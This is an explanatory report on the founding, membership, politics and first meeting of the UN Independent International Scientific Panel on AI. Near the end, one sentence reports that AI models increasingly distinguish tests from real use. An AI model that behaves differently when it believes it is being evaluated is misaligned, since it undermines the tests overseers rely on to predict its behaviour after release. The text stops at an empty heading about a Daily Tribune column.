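# The First Meeting of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (March 2026)

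## What the Panel is and how it came to exist

The forty members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI first met on 3 March 2026, online. UN Secretary-General António Guterres addressed them. They elected as co-chairs the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who won the 2018 Turing Award, and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa, a Nobel Peace Prize laureate. The Panel's task, according to the UN's *FAQ*, is to write a yearly scientific assessment of the opportunities, risks and impacts of artificial intelligence. It presents the assessment at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly UN forum for governments and others. Members serve for three years and have no regulatory power.

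### The Advisory Body and the Global Digital Compact

The proposal came from the High-level Advisory Body on AI (the Advisory Body), a temporary group of experts that Guterres convened in October 2023 to recommend how countries might govern AI together. The Advisory Body published its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, in September 2024.

The Advisory Body argued that a scientific panel could help policymakers, who struggled to tell hype from reality. Fundamental AI research had been moving into private companies, partly because computing power costs so much, and the Advisory Body wanted a source that could narrow the knowledge gap between the companies that own the expensive laboratories and everyone else. It also argued that many countries had too little say in AI governance. It checked which countries were parties to seven prominent AI initiatives from outside the UN, including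 the OECD's AI principles and the Bletchley Declaration of 2023. Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States belonged to all seven, while 118 countries, most of them in the global South, belonged to none.

The report's first recommendation was an independent panel of scientists that would publish an annual survey of AI, quarterly digests on uses of AI for development, and extra reports whenever a new risk emerged. The panel would collect, condense and translate what others had found, and would not necessarily do its own research. The Advisory Body thought no precedent suited AI well enough to copy, including the obvious one, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate science for governments. The report's second recommendation was a twice-yearly policy dialogue at the UN, where governments could discuss the panel's reports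 among other business.

The Panel grew out of the Advisory Body's report but, unlike the Advisory Body, cannot recommend policies. In *Amid Rising Global Tensions, Secretary-General Urges Trusted Scientific Guidance on Artificial Intelligence*, Guterres told the Panel's new members how their work differed from the Advisory Body's: "Their work was policy-oriented. Yours is scientific."

Governments took up both recommendations within the month. On 22 September 2024 the General Assembly, in which all 193 UN member states sit, adopted the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation annexed to the broader Pact for the Future. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN's agency for digital technology, reproduces the relevant passage in *Objective 5. Enhance international governance of artificial intelligence*. In paragraph 56 the member states committed to establishing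 a scientific panel with balanced geographic representation and starting a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. They settled almost nothing else about either, and in paragraph 57 they left the size, membership and working rules to further negotiation.

### The negotiations of 2025

Two ambassadors, Maritza Chan Valverde of Costa Rica and Héctor José Gómez Hernández of Spain, ran that round. The President of the General Assembly had appointed them in November 2024, according to the Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *The UN approves the creation of a Scientific Panel* (2025). They held the first consultation on 17 January 2025. The timetable in the United Nations' *AI Panel and Dialogue* shows that delegates then went through the opening draft five times and its first revision three times before the end of May.

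The plan for the Panel changed a good deal during drafting. CADE, a civil society project that follows digital policy, describes the first version, dated 19 March, in *Zero draft resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue*. Under that version, the Secretary-General would have appointed an Expert Committee of 20 to run the work, and the General Assembly would have elected an Advisory Committee of 40 to "contribute" to it. It was unclear what "contribute" meant, and civil society groups warned in ARTICLE 19's *Joint Letter on the AI Panel and Global Dialogue Modalities Resolution* (2025) that the Advisory Committee could neutralise the experts' findings.

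The next version, dated 15 May, proposed a single panel of forty. According to CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue*, a 20-person appointment committee would have picked the members. The Secretary-General would have named half of the committee, and a new subsidiary of the General Assembly, the "Plenary on AI", would have elected the other half from governments' nominees. The Plenary would also have met twice a year to discuss the Panel's work. The second revision of the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025), dated 4 June, dropped both the committee and the Plenary. Under that draft, the Secretary-General recommends forty people and the General Assembly appoints them, which is the method that was finally adopted.

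The rule on conflicts of interest changed during drafting. According to *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025), the opening draft required experts to disclose their interests in full. The June draft only encouraged candidates to do so, but disclosure was compulsory again in the United Nations draft of 17 July.

That July draft was supposed to be the last. Chan Valverde and Gómez Hernández (2025) circulated it under a "silence procedure", which meant it would count as agreed unless a delegation objected by one o'clock the next afternoon. Presumably somebody objected, because the text that the General Assembly adopted in August differs from it in several places. The final version limits how many members can share a nationality, while the July draft limited only how many could share an affiliation. The adopted text also directs the Secretary-General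 to give "due consideration" to candidates whom governments nominate, a phrase from the June draft that the July draft had left out.

The biggest late change was to the Global Dialogue's intended outcome. CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue* traces this change through the drafts. In late June the plan was a General Assembly resolution on AI governance, which proved contentious. In July it was a declaration to be negotiated by governments. The final text provides only for consultations on "common understandings".

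The General Assembly adopted the result, Resolution 79/325, by consensus on 26 August 2025. Consensus at the UN means that no state asked for a vote, not necessarily that every state was in favour. According to the UN's summary of the meeting, *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*, Iraq spoke for the G77 and China, the negotiating bloc of 134 developing countries. It said that the group had shown "considerable flexibility" but that nobody should take this for a retreat on capacity-building and full participation. Denmark, for the European Union, stressed the Panel's scientific independence. At the same meeting, the United States forced a recorded vote on a different text, about cooperation with a grouping of former Soviet states, and cast the only vote against it. It did not ask for a vote on the AI resolution but, as Newsday reported, objected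 to the Panel once the members' names were known.

### What the resolution lays down

The Panel's founding text, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), has four pages and twelve numbered paragraphs. The first three paragraphs contain most of the rules governing the Panel.

In paragraph 1, the General Assembly set the Panel's size at 40 members and their term at three years. The Advisory Body had suggested 30 to 50 members and a term of three to five years. Members serve "in their personal capacity", so they do not represent or take instructions from any government, employer or institution, and their signatures on a report do not commit those bodies. Guterres told the members that they were independent of the United Nations as well.

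The phrase settles whom members answer to but doesn't restrict who pays their salaries. Morse and colleagues had wanted to close the expert committee to anyone with current ties to industry or government, but the General Assembly did not go that far. Paragraph 2 requires candidates to disclose any financial, professional or personal interest that might affect their impartiality, and members to keep their disclosures up to date. Paragraph 3 excludes no one by occupation except employees of the UN system. It also allows no more than two members of the same nationality or with the same affiliation, and asks for regional and gender balance.

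The Panel's main product is an annual summary report. It may also publish thematic briefs, which are shorter papers on a single subject, "as it deems necessary", so members can take up a fast-moving subject without waiting for a government to ask. Both the report and the briefs are based on "synthesizing and analysing existing research", and the Panel does not run experiments.

The annual report must also be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", which means the Panel gives evidence that bears on a choice and leaves the choice to others. The Panel released its first publication, the *Preliminary Report*, on 1 July 2026. The report's web page gives as its central warning that "current safeguards cannot keep pace with the growth of AI's capabilities". This warning is clearly relevant to policy, but it is still a claim about the world that further evidence could support or undermine. The Panel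 may not tell governments what to do, as Secretary-General Guterres did at the launch when he said, "My message to governments is simple: do not wait," according to Global Issues' *‘The science is here’* (2026).

In practice the distinction is less clear than the two examples suggest. A reader who learns that safeguards are falling behind can guess which way the members lean, and deciding which finding to call central already involves judgement. The rule still has some effect, because the warning is compatible with stricter law, slower releases, more money for safety research, or a decision to live with the risk, and the Panel has to leave all of those options open.

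Under the resolution, the Panel's members elect two co-chairs, one from a developed and one from a developing country, and up to three vice-chairs, taking geography and gender into account. They may set up working groups as needed and consult outside experts informally. Up to twice a year, the co-chairs report on progress to the General Assembly and hear governments' views. The resolution does not require the Panel to act on these views, and according to the UN's FAQ, the Panel's findings do not need UN approval.

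The preamble confines the Panel and the Global Dialogue to "the non-military domain". The General Assembly deals with military AI separately, for instance in its *UNGA Resolution on AI in the military domain* (2024). A study of autonomous weapons is therefore outside the Panel's remit. It is less clear whether the Panel could study software that finds weaknesses in computer networks, which is useful to both armies and criminals, because the resolution contains no test for deciding when such a subject counts as military.

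The Panel's funding and permanence are both uncertain. The Secretary-General has to find staff for it "within existing resources", which at the UN means without a new budget. Paragraph 11 invites states, companies and foundations to make voluntary contributions, on condition that these are public. The FAQ calls the Panel a "standing" mechanism, but under paragraph 12 the General Assembly "may" decide on its continuation when it reviews the Global Digital Compact, in the session that opens in September 2027. According to IISD's dates, the first members' term runs until 11 February 2029, so governments will be able to reconsider the whole arrangement while those members are still in office.

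### The Global Dialogue, and the limits of both bodies

The same resolution created the Global Dialogue. It meets once a year for up to two days, alternating between Geneva and New York, and is open to governments, companies, academics and civil society. Its agenda covers safe and trustworthy systems, help for countries that lack computing power and skills, human rights, human oversight, open-source models, and whether different countries' rules can work together. The first full session took place in Geneva in July 2026, and the next is due in New York in May 2027.

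The Panel reports what researchers know and where they disagree, and governments discuss what to do at the Global Dialogue. Every government receives the report at the same time. This may be the most useful part of the design for a country with no AI research institute of its own, because its delegates can arrive with the same evidence as delegates from a country that has several.

The Advisory Body had compared this pairing to the one between the IPCC and the UN's climate conferences, though the Global Dialogue is weaker than those conferences. Climate conferences negotiate agreements, such as the Paris Agreement. The Global Dialogue is a discussion forum, as Global Partners Digital's *UN AI Governance* points out, and it produces a summary by its two co-chairs. After the 2027 session, those summaries will feed into the review of the Global Digital Compact, where governments could in principle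 agree on something firmer.

The Panel has no power to compel anyone. According to the FAQ, it "will not set rules, enforce standards or prescribe policy". The resolution gives it no right to inspect a company, test an unreleased model or demand internal data. Its members work from existing research and whatever outside experts choose to tell them. This limits how far the Panel can address the Advisory Body's original complaint that AI companies know far more about their systems than governments do. It can spread published knowledge more evenly among countries, but it has no means of its own to obtain what the companies keep private.

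## How the forty members were chosen, and who voted against

### The open call and the Secretary-General's list

Guterres had to advertise the places publicly before recommending forty names to the General Assembly. Negotiators had disagreed over who could nominate candidates. According to *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, the bloc of developing countries wanted governments to be more involved in nominating experts. Richer countries opposed any channel through which governments might influence the Panel. As a compromise, individuals applied for themselves, but governments could also nominate candidates.

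The UN's *Open Call for Candidates* ran from 25 September to 31 October 2025. It sought people who study AI itself, people who apply it in fields such as health and engineering, and people who work on its consequences, including ethics and international law. Applicants filled in an online form and emailed a CV of up to three pages, all in English. The post is unpaid. The language requirement and the lack of pay probably both affected who applied. A salaried professor, for example, can give three years of spare time more easily than someone running a small organisation in a poor country.

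More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied, according to the United Nations FAQ, so about one applicant in 65 got a place. Three UN bodies reviewed the applications: the ITU, UNESCO (the UN's agency for education, science and culture) and the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, which handles technology policy in the UN Secretariat. Guterres called this an "independent review" in *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*. That slightly overstates its independence, because the technology office answers to Guterres, although the ITU and UNESCO have their own heads and governing bodies.

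Guterres announced the list on 4 February 2026. His technology envoy, Amandeep Gill, told journalists that the forty had globally recognised expertise and that geography and gender had also counted, according to UN News' *AI ‘moving at the speed of light’ warns Guterres*. The FAQ adds that reviewers assessed every candidate's expertise before anyone weighed the balance of disciplines, regions and sexes. It doesn't include a shortlist, scores or reviewers' names, and it doesn't identify the members whom governments had nominated.

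### The vote of 12 February 2026

The General Assembly considered the list eight days later, on 12 February. According to the UN (2026) summary of the meeting, the United States asked for a recorded vote, in which the UN publishes each country's position. The Assembly often makes appointments without a recorded vote. At the start of the same meeting, it had filled two seats on a UN oversight body without a vote, one of them with an American.

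The Assembly appointed the forty members by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The members' terms began on the day of the vote.

The news agency AP (2026) reported that American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, along with Russia and China. It called the result overwhelming, which is fair among the countries that voted, but the votes in favour came from about three-fifths of the UN's 193 members, and 72 members took no recorded position. Those 72 were not necessarily opposed, since delegations often miss votes and countries that fall too far behind on their dues can lose the right to vote.

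The UN summary records no explanation from Paraguay or Tunisia. Both belong to the G77, which supported the list in a statement at the same meeting, so the bloc was less united than its statement suggested. Ukraine said it supported the Panel but had "serious reservations" about the Russian member, Andrei Neznamov, over a possible conflict of interest. The Assembly voted on all forty names together, so Ukraine could not vote against him alone and abstained on the whole list.

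### The American objection

Lauren Lovelace, a counsellor at the US mission, registered a "strong objection" to the Panel "as currently constituted" and called it and the Global Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". Lovelace argued that the UN should focus on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid, and should not try to "regulate or stifle" technologies that will decide economic and strategic competition. According to AP, the United States also said it would not "cede authority over AI" to international bodies that authoritarian governments might influence, and was concerned about "the non-transparent way" in which the UN had chosen the members.

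The argument about the mandate is legally weak. Article 13 of the UN Charter requires the General Assembly to initiate studies that promote international cooperation in economic, social, educational and health matters, and a yearly review of AI research easily fits that description. The resolution also doesn't call on any country to cede authority, and the Panel can't regulate anything or recommend that others do.

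The American objection is stronger as a worry about what the Panel might lead to. *Engaging the UN Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence for the Global South* (Danish, 2026), a paper for the South Centre, a research organisation of developing countries, predicts that the Panel will "shape the global evidence base". If it does, its findings could be used to support laws that bind American companies abroad, and the United States has no veto over those findings. Several of the Panel's supporters also wanted more than evidence. The G77's *Statement on behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2026) called for "comprehensive international frameworks" on AI governance, the kind of arrangement the United States hoped to prevent.

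When Guterres announced the list of members, a reporter asked him about AI in war zones such as Gaza. According to *Secretary-General's Press Conference on the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence*, he replied that the "weaponization of AI" was a major concern and that he hoped the Panel would clarify which technologies existed and how people were using them. His reply gave the Americans a better example of overreach than any that Lovelace used. It didn't extend the Panel's remit to military AI, but a government that already feared the mandate would grow had some reason to take note.

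The complaint about transparency also has some basis, because the UN explained little about how it chose among 2,600 people. The G77 had asked for a transparent, inclusive and merit-based process. In its statement, it praised the list's geographical breadth but did not say whether the process had been transparent.

The United States' earlier support for international work on AI is awkward for its case. In March 2024 the General Assembly adopted by consensus a resolution on AI that the United States had proposed and more than 120 countries had co-sponsored, according to *Statement from National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2024). *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, from CSIS, another American think tank, notes that the first Trump administration endorsed the OECD's AI principles in 2019 and helped found the Global Partnership on AI in 2020. A government may change its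 mind, though, and it can accept a statement of principles while rejecting a standing body.

It is unclear why the United States waited until February to object. The second Trump administration's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, already opposed international bodies creating frameworks for AI governance, as Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026) recounts. Yet when the General Assembly created the Panel a month later, the United States let the resolution pass without a vote. Only the members' names were new in February. "As currently constituted" may have referred to them, but most of what Lovelace said applied to any UN panel on AI and would have made as much sense in August.

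### The replies

Almost no one answered the American argument directly. Uruguay, speaking for the G77 and China before the vote, regretted "that a vote has been called on such an important matter". It supported the Panel partly on grounds of sovereignty, which Lovelace had also invoked. For the United States, sovereignty meant keeping international bodies away from its AI industry, while the G77 wanted impartial scientific advice so that developing countries could build up "technological autonomy" and design their own policies. Governments find this difficult when they have to rely on foreign companies for explanations of those companies' products.

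Spain came closest to a rebuttal. Speaking also for Costa Rica, it argued that AI makes countries interdependent and so requires "governance frameworks that no State can build by itself". This is a good argument for cooperation, but it probably did not reassure the United States, because it linked a panel that only reviews research to the building of governance frameworks. Spain also offered to host the Panel's first in-person meeting.

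Cyprus spoke for the European Union and a group of other countries that included Australia, Canada, Israel, South Korea and Ukraine. It called on the members to uphold the Panel's scientific excellence and independence, on which its legitimacy would depend. The United Kingdom agreed, and urged the members to decide together how they would write reports, use evidence and handle disagreements, and then to publish those procedures. Publishing them would partly address the American complaint about transparency, but only for the Panel's future work, not for the selection of its members.

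China wanted the Panel to treat capacity-building (help for countries that lack skills and equipment) as a "core issue". Iran asked that developing countries be heard. Mexico praised the "solid balance" of the list and, like the G77, regretted the vote.

### Where the members come from and where they work

The UN's official list, *Panel Members*, names 19 women and 21 men from 37 countries. China, Germany and the United States have two members each, the most that the resolution allows. Two other sources give country counts that don't match the list. Ressa told the General Assembly in June 2026 that the members came from 33 countries, according to the automatic transcript in the UN's *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026). Envoy's magazine article *The Illusion of Inclusion* gives 40.

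Each entry on the list gives a country and a short description of the person's work, which often shows that the person works in a different country. Hoda Heidari, listed under Iran, teaches at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. The table sorts the forty by the UN's regional groups, with Türkiye and the United States counted in the Western group. "Split" means that a member has a post abroad and also has either a post or an institution they helped found in their own country. "Unclear" means that the entry doesn't show where the member works. The one exception is Haitao Song of China, who is counted as working at home because AP places Song at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, although the entry lists no employer.

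| Regional group | Members | Women | Work in own country | Work abroad | Split | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 8 | 5 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Asia-Pacific | 10 | 3 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Eastern Europe | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Latin America and Caribbean | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Western Europe and others | 15 | 7 | 9 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Total | 40 | 19 | 22 | 10 | 4 | 4 |

At least ten members work outside the country under which the UN lists them. Five of them work in the United States: Heidari; Adji Bousso Dieng of Senegal and Aleksandra Korolova of Latvia, both at Princeton; Alvitta Ottley of Saint Kitts and Nevis, at Washington University in St. Louis; and Silvio Savarese of Italy, at Salesforce and Stanford. With the two Americans, Vipin Kumar and Martha Palmer, seven members work in the United States, though its nationals may hold only two seats. The total is eight if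 it includes Ressa, who has a chair at Columbia University as well as a news organisation in the Philippines.

None of this breaks the rules, because the resolution limits members by nationality and affiliation but not by country of work. The affiliation limit may have affected the selection, though, since Princeton and ETH Zurich, the Swiss technical university, each have two members, the maximum allowed.

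Nationality and workplace differ most often among the African members. Only two of the eight clearly work in their own country: Vukosi Marivate at the University of Pretoria in South Africa and Joyce Nakatumba Nabende at Makerere University in Uganda. Girmaw Abebe Tadesse of Ethiopia runs a Microsoft laboratory in Kenya. Dieng works in the United States, Mennatallah El-Assady of Egypt in Switzerland, and Rita Orji of Nigeria in Canada. Tegawendé Bissyandé is a professor in Luxembourg but co-founded an AI centre at a university in Burkina Faso. The entry for Awa Bousso Dramé of Cabo Verde lists a company, CoastGIS, but not its location. In the Asia-Pacific group, seven of the ten members work in their own countries.

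Envoy's article argues that most members were educated in North America and Europe and made their careers in the global North. About half the members come from outside the developing world, so the 19 from the G77 and China are a better test of this criticism. Ten of them work in developing countries, including two in Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, which are rich but belong to the G77. Five work in North America or Europe, two are split between the two groups, and two are unclear. The criticism is therefore partly right but overstates the pattern, at least for current jobs. The official list gives too few members' universities to test the claim about education.

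These numbers are easy to overinterpret. Dieng doesn't represent Senegal on the Panel, and wouldn't even if she worked in Dakar. Scientists who move abroad keep their languages and often their research partners. Bissyandé, for example, has a centre in Burkina Faso. Distance can also help them stay independent. An Iranian at an American university is presumably harder for Tehran to pressure than one at an Iranian university. But someone who left fifteen years ago may have little recent experience of running a laboratory through power cuts or paying for computing time in a weak currency.

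The resolution requires "balanced" representation but doesn't define it, and there is no obvious standard. Africa has 54 UN member states and eight seats on the Panel, while the Western group has 29 states and 15 seats. Allocating seats by number of states would give Africa more, but allocating them by where AI researchers work would almost certainly give it fewer than eight.

The nationality of the members may matter less than the research available to them. The Panel reviews existing studies, so if nobody has studied how AI affects clinics in Burkina Faso, a member from Burkina Faso has nothing to cite. According to the UN transcript, the European Union asked at the June meeting how the Panel would capture evidence from developing countries, where data is scarcer, and take account of the research agendas of institutions with less money. Ressa replied that the global South was "very well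 represented" and that its members pushed the Panel to look for opportunities as well as risks. Her reply addressed the Panel's membership but not where the missing studies would come from.

### What they work on

Thirty-one of the forty work mainly in computer science, data science or engineering, going by the descriptions on the official list. Most are academics, though several work for technology companies. The other nine are:

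- two physicists, Melahat Bilge Demirköz and Román Orús
- a philosopher, Mark Coeckelbergh
- a physician by training, Bilal Mateen
- a journalist, Ressa
- a scholar of children's rights online, Sonia Livingstone
- a specialist in AI regulation, Neznamov
- an environmental scientist, Dramé
- a former chief economist of Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, Leslie Teo, who now leads work on a language model for Southeast Asia

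Some of these could go in another column, since Orús also leads research at a technology company and Dramé works on AI. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute did its own count and also found a "clear bias towards computer science and engineering", with two members in physics and one each in fields such as philosophy, law and medicine. When Ressa described the Panel to the General Assembly, she mentioned philosophers, journalists, doctors, lawyers and economists, though the Panel has roughly one of each.

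The Panel's computer scientists work on a range of subjects. El-Assady, Orji, Ottley and Juho Kim of South Korea study how people interact with computers, and Korolova studies the effects of AI on society. The Panel also has to assess AI's impact on jobs and growth, and it later set up a working group on that subject, but its forty members include a single former economist. It can consult outside experts informally, and will probably need to do so on economics.

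The panel also has few specialists in keeping advanced AI systems safe, and only three entries point clearly to such work. Bengio is co-president of LawZero, a non-profit that develops safer kinds of AI. Maximilian Nickel leads research at Meta on alignment, or getting AI systems to do what people intend. Qinghua Lu contributes to national and international safety efforts from Australia's research agency. The entries are short, so other members may well have relevant experience that is not listed.

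## Guterres's address to the first meeting and the newspaper column drawn from it

Guterres's speech on 3 March was short, and most of it explained why the world needed the Panel. He told the members that AI was advancing ever faster and that no country, company or field of research could fully understand it alone. Without facts, he said, people become fearful and trust breaks down. The world therefore needed a shared scientific account of AI, and the Panel had a few months to produce the first one. He had been making parts of this case since 4 February, when he announced the list of members.

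### The case for a shared account

Guterres gave little evidence that AI was speeding up. He recalled that when he mentioned artificial intelligence in his first speech to the General Assembly, in 2017, only two other world leaders, whom he didn't name, used the term. But that story is about how slowly politicians noticed AI. He could have cited *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of research on the risks of advanced AI that Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) had published a month earlier. They found that AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by taking actions themselves, could reliably complete some programming jobs that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year before.

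Guterres also made the much bolder prediction that progress would "never in the future" be as slow as it was then. Bengio and colleagues thought progress before 2030 could plausibly slow down, continue at the same rate or accelerate dramatically. Progress has sped up since March, so Guterres has been right so far, but the research available to him didn't justify that much confidence.

The claim that nobody sees the full picture is easier to defend. Several speakers gave examples on 20 February, in a session Guterres opened at the AI Impact Summit in Delhi. According to Digital Watch's *Why science metters in global AI governance* (2026), Balaraman Ravindran, a Panel member from the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, said the stories about AI's social effects all came from the West, and asked what was happening in India. Soumya Swaminathan, a former chief scientist of the World Health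 Organization, recalled that some of its COVID-19 recommendations had suited rich countries but not poor ones. A panel drawn from so many countries should be better at noticing such gaps than one government's advisers. Still, Guterres made ignorance sound more evenly spread than it is, since AI companies know their own models far better than anyone else does.

Guterres based his claim that a lack of facts leads to fear and division on his own experience as a politician and diplomat. Anne Bouverot, France's special envoy for AI, had given a more specific example in Delhi. She said that people who expect AI to eliminate jobs tend to favour a universal basic income, while those who expect it to change jobs favour retraining. Better evidence about employment could narrow that dispute.

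The panel may not narrow disagreements between governments very far, because the experts disagree too. Bengio told the same session that AI scientists, perhaps unlike climate scientists, don't always agree on what to expect or even how to interpret existing research. He wanted reviews of the science to show where researchers agree, where the evidence is strong and where there are only clues. Governments could accept such an account and still draw opposite conclusions from it. Some of their disputes also have little to do with facts. For example, no study of AI could settle the disagreement in February between the United States and the G77 about who should have authority over AI.

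It's also doubtful that more facts will mean less fear. Guterres had summed up his message in Delhi as "Less hype, less fear. More facts and evidence." Yet Bengio argued there that policymakers should pay attention to a possible catastrophe even when nobody can prove it will happen. Readers of an accurate account of such a risk might reasonably become more afraid.

### The deadline

Members had about four months before the Global Dialogue opened on 6 July to agree on working methods, set priorities, form working groups and write what Guterres called a "substantive, evidence-based assessment". The IPCC takes six to seven years over each cycle of reports, and its counterpart for biodiversity takes three, according to CFR. The 2026 Safety Report took Bengio and colleagues about a year from the start of planning, with more than 30 writers and 14 secretariat staff.

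Guterres was right that a slow report on AI would be out of date, but working faster doesn't close the evidence gap, the delay between deploying an AI system and having solid studies of its effects. Bengio pointed out in Delhi that studies involving people take months, during which AI keeps changing. Swaminathan said that during the pandemic she and her colleagues had to review a couple of hundred publications a day, so rapid reviewing is possible when the studies exist, but for many effects of AI they don't exist yet. Bengio and colleagues call the resulting problem an "evidence dilemma", in which governments may lock in measures that don't work if they act early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait.

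Guterres promised the members the UN's full support but didn't mention a budget. At his press conference on 4 February, a South African reporter had asked how the UN could support the Panel when it expected to run out of money in July. Guterres answered that there would be "a lot of possibilities of finding funding" and that he was sure countries would pay their dues. The members published their report on time, on 1 July, but called it preliminary and left the first comprehensive one for 2027.

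### From shared facts to workable solutions

Guterres said the Panel's work would help decision-makers move from competing claims to shared facts, and then "from shared facts to workable solutions". The second step is the least clear in the speech. He listed the solutions as effective guardrails, innovation for the common good and stronger international cooperation. But the resolution requires the Panel's report to be non-prescriptive, so members can't recommend any of these.

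Guterres can be read as asking the members for nothing outside their mandate, which would avoid the conflict, because he said that decision-makers would do the moving. He had made the same distinction in Delhi on 20 February, when he said, "Science informs, but humans decide." *Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights* shows him making it again in July, when he expected evidence from the Panel and direction from the governments.

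Guterres, however, had already decided roughly what the solutions were. Guardrails, innovation and cooperation were also his three aims on 4 February, before the Panel had any members. A government that read the Panel's evidence and concluded that a particular guardrail's drawbacks outweighed its benefits would also be responding to the facts.

Other phrases in the speech went further than the resolution. Guterres described the Panel as "dedicated to helping shape the trajectory of artificial intelligence", while the UN General Assembly created it "to promote scientific understanding". He told the members that AI would shape peace and security but did not mention that the resolution limits them to non-military matters. These loose phrases in a welcome speech have no legal force, but they could matter to a member unsure how close to policy the report should come.

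In Delhi on 20 February, Guterres had argued that once countries agree on how to test AI systems and measure risk, their rules become compatible, and a start-up in New Delhi can sell abroad because the benchmarks are the same. Bengio and colleagues report that AI models increasingly distinguish between a test and real use, so which tests still predict a model's behaviour after release is a scientific question. The Panel could review the research on that question and leave governments or standards bodies to decide which tests to require.

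This works only if governments accept the Panel's facts. Tony Oweke of CFR, who previously represented the G77 and China in UN negotiations on AI, points out that governments help to set the IPCC's questions, review its drafts and approve its summaries. This makes the IPCC slow and exposes it to politics, but it also gives governments a part in the result, which they don't have in the Panel's reports. Oweke warns that scientists who are completely isolated from governments can produce findings that policymakers consider irrelevant. Guterres presented independence only as a reason to trust the Panel and didn't discuss how to persuade a government that had voted against the Panel.

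Guterres was more openly political at the opening of the Delhi summit. UN headquarters dates his speech, *Secretary-General's remarks at the AI Impact Summit Opening Ceremony*, to 18 February, while the UN's India office dates it to 19 February. He said the future of AI must not be "left to the whims of a few billionaires" and called for a $3 billion fund to give developing countries skills, data and affordable computing power. He was probably sensible to leave this out when he welcomed a group of independent scientists, some of whom work for large technology companies. But in Delhi he had also urged governments, industry and civil society to contribute to the Panel's work, and that appeal would have been worth repeating because the Panel depends on what companies choose to disclose.

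### Whether the Panel is the first of its kind

Guterres told the members that they represented "something the world has never seen before" and called the Panel "first-of-its-kind, one-of-a-kind". On 4 February he had called it the first "global, fully independent scientific body" dedicated to closing the AI knowledge gap. He repeated that description in the United Nations' *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel* (2026), when the preliminary report came out.

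The International AI Safety Report is the obvious challenge to this claim. Bengio chairs it, and its second edition appeared a month before the Panel met. Journalists had described the report in the same words two years earlier. *International expert panel for AI Safety report unveiled* (Landi, 2024) called it a "first-of-its-kind international scientific report". The series goes back to the British government's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The UK government commissioned it, according to *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report).

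| | UN Panel | International AI Safety Report |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | General Assembly resolution, 2025 | Bletchley Park summit, 2023 |
| Authors | 40 members with two co-chairs | One chair and more than 30 writers |
| Governments' role | Appoint the members by vote in the General Assembly | Nominate advisers who comment on drafts |
| Subject | Opportunities, risks and impacts of non-military AI | Emerging risks from the most capable general-purpose AI |
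| Output | Yearly report and optional thematic briefs | Report, with editions in January 2025 and February 2026 |
| Policy recommendations | None | None |
| Secretariat | UN technology office, ITU and UNESCO | UK AI Security Institute and Mila, the Quebec institute that Bengio founded |

The Panel has a better claim to be global than the 2026 Safety Report. Only 29 countries nominated advisers for the report, three of them African (Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda). All 193 UN members could vote on the Panel, and eight of its members are African. The Panel also covers more subjects, including the benefits of AI. This difference was smaller when the first Safety Report covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects. Bengio and colleagues dropped these from the second report, partly so that it would complement the UN's work.

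It is harder to argue that the Panel was the first independent body. The Safety Report's writers had full discretion over its content, and the advisers whom governments nominated gave only technical feedback. The British government provides much of the report's secretariat and owns the copyright, but UN officials also run the Panel's secretariat. The Safety Report also had written procedures from the start. According to the UK government (2024), these allow the report to note dissenting views when experts can't reach consensus. The Panel's members had not yet agreed on any working methods when Guterres addressed them.

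The United Nations also distinguishes the Panel from "one-off reports or time-limited initiatives". The Safety Report doesn't fit that description well, since it has had two editions, but the Panel's fixed membership makes it more of a standing body than a team that writes a report.

The two projects also share people besides Bengio. Panel members Teresa Ludermir of Brazil and Bernhard Schölkopf of Germany were senior advisers to the 2026 Safety Report. Ravindran was India's nominee among the report's advisers in July 2025, according to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* membership list. The UN's nominee was Amandeep Gill, who now coordinates the Panel's secretariat. Guterres told the members that they were "not starting from zero", but the only predecessor he mentioned was the Advisory Body, whose job was to recommend policy. The Safety Report was a closer model for the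 Panel because both review research.

The United States had a nominee on the July 2025 list too, a lawyer from its Commerce Department. The 2026 Safety Report doesn't name the United States among the countries that nominated advisers. So the American government seems to have no official role in either project, although two Americans sit on the Panel in their personal capacity.

A narrower version of Guterres's claim is true, since the Panel is the first scientific body on AI that the UN's member states created together, and it studies AI's benefits as well as its risks. The headline of Desmarais (2026), *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm*, is harder to defend, because safety is only part of the Panel's remit and the Safety Report had already covered it.

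### The Daily Tribune column

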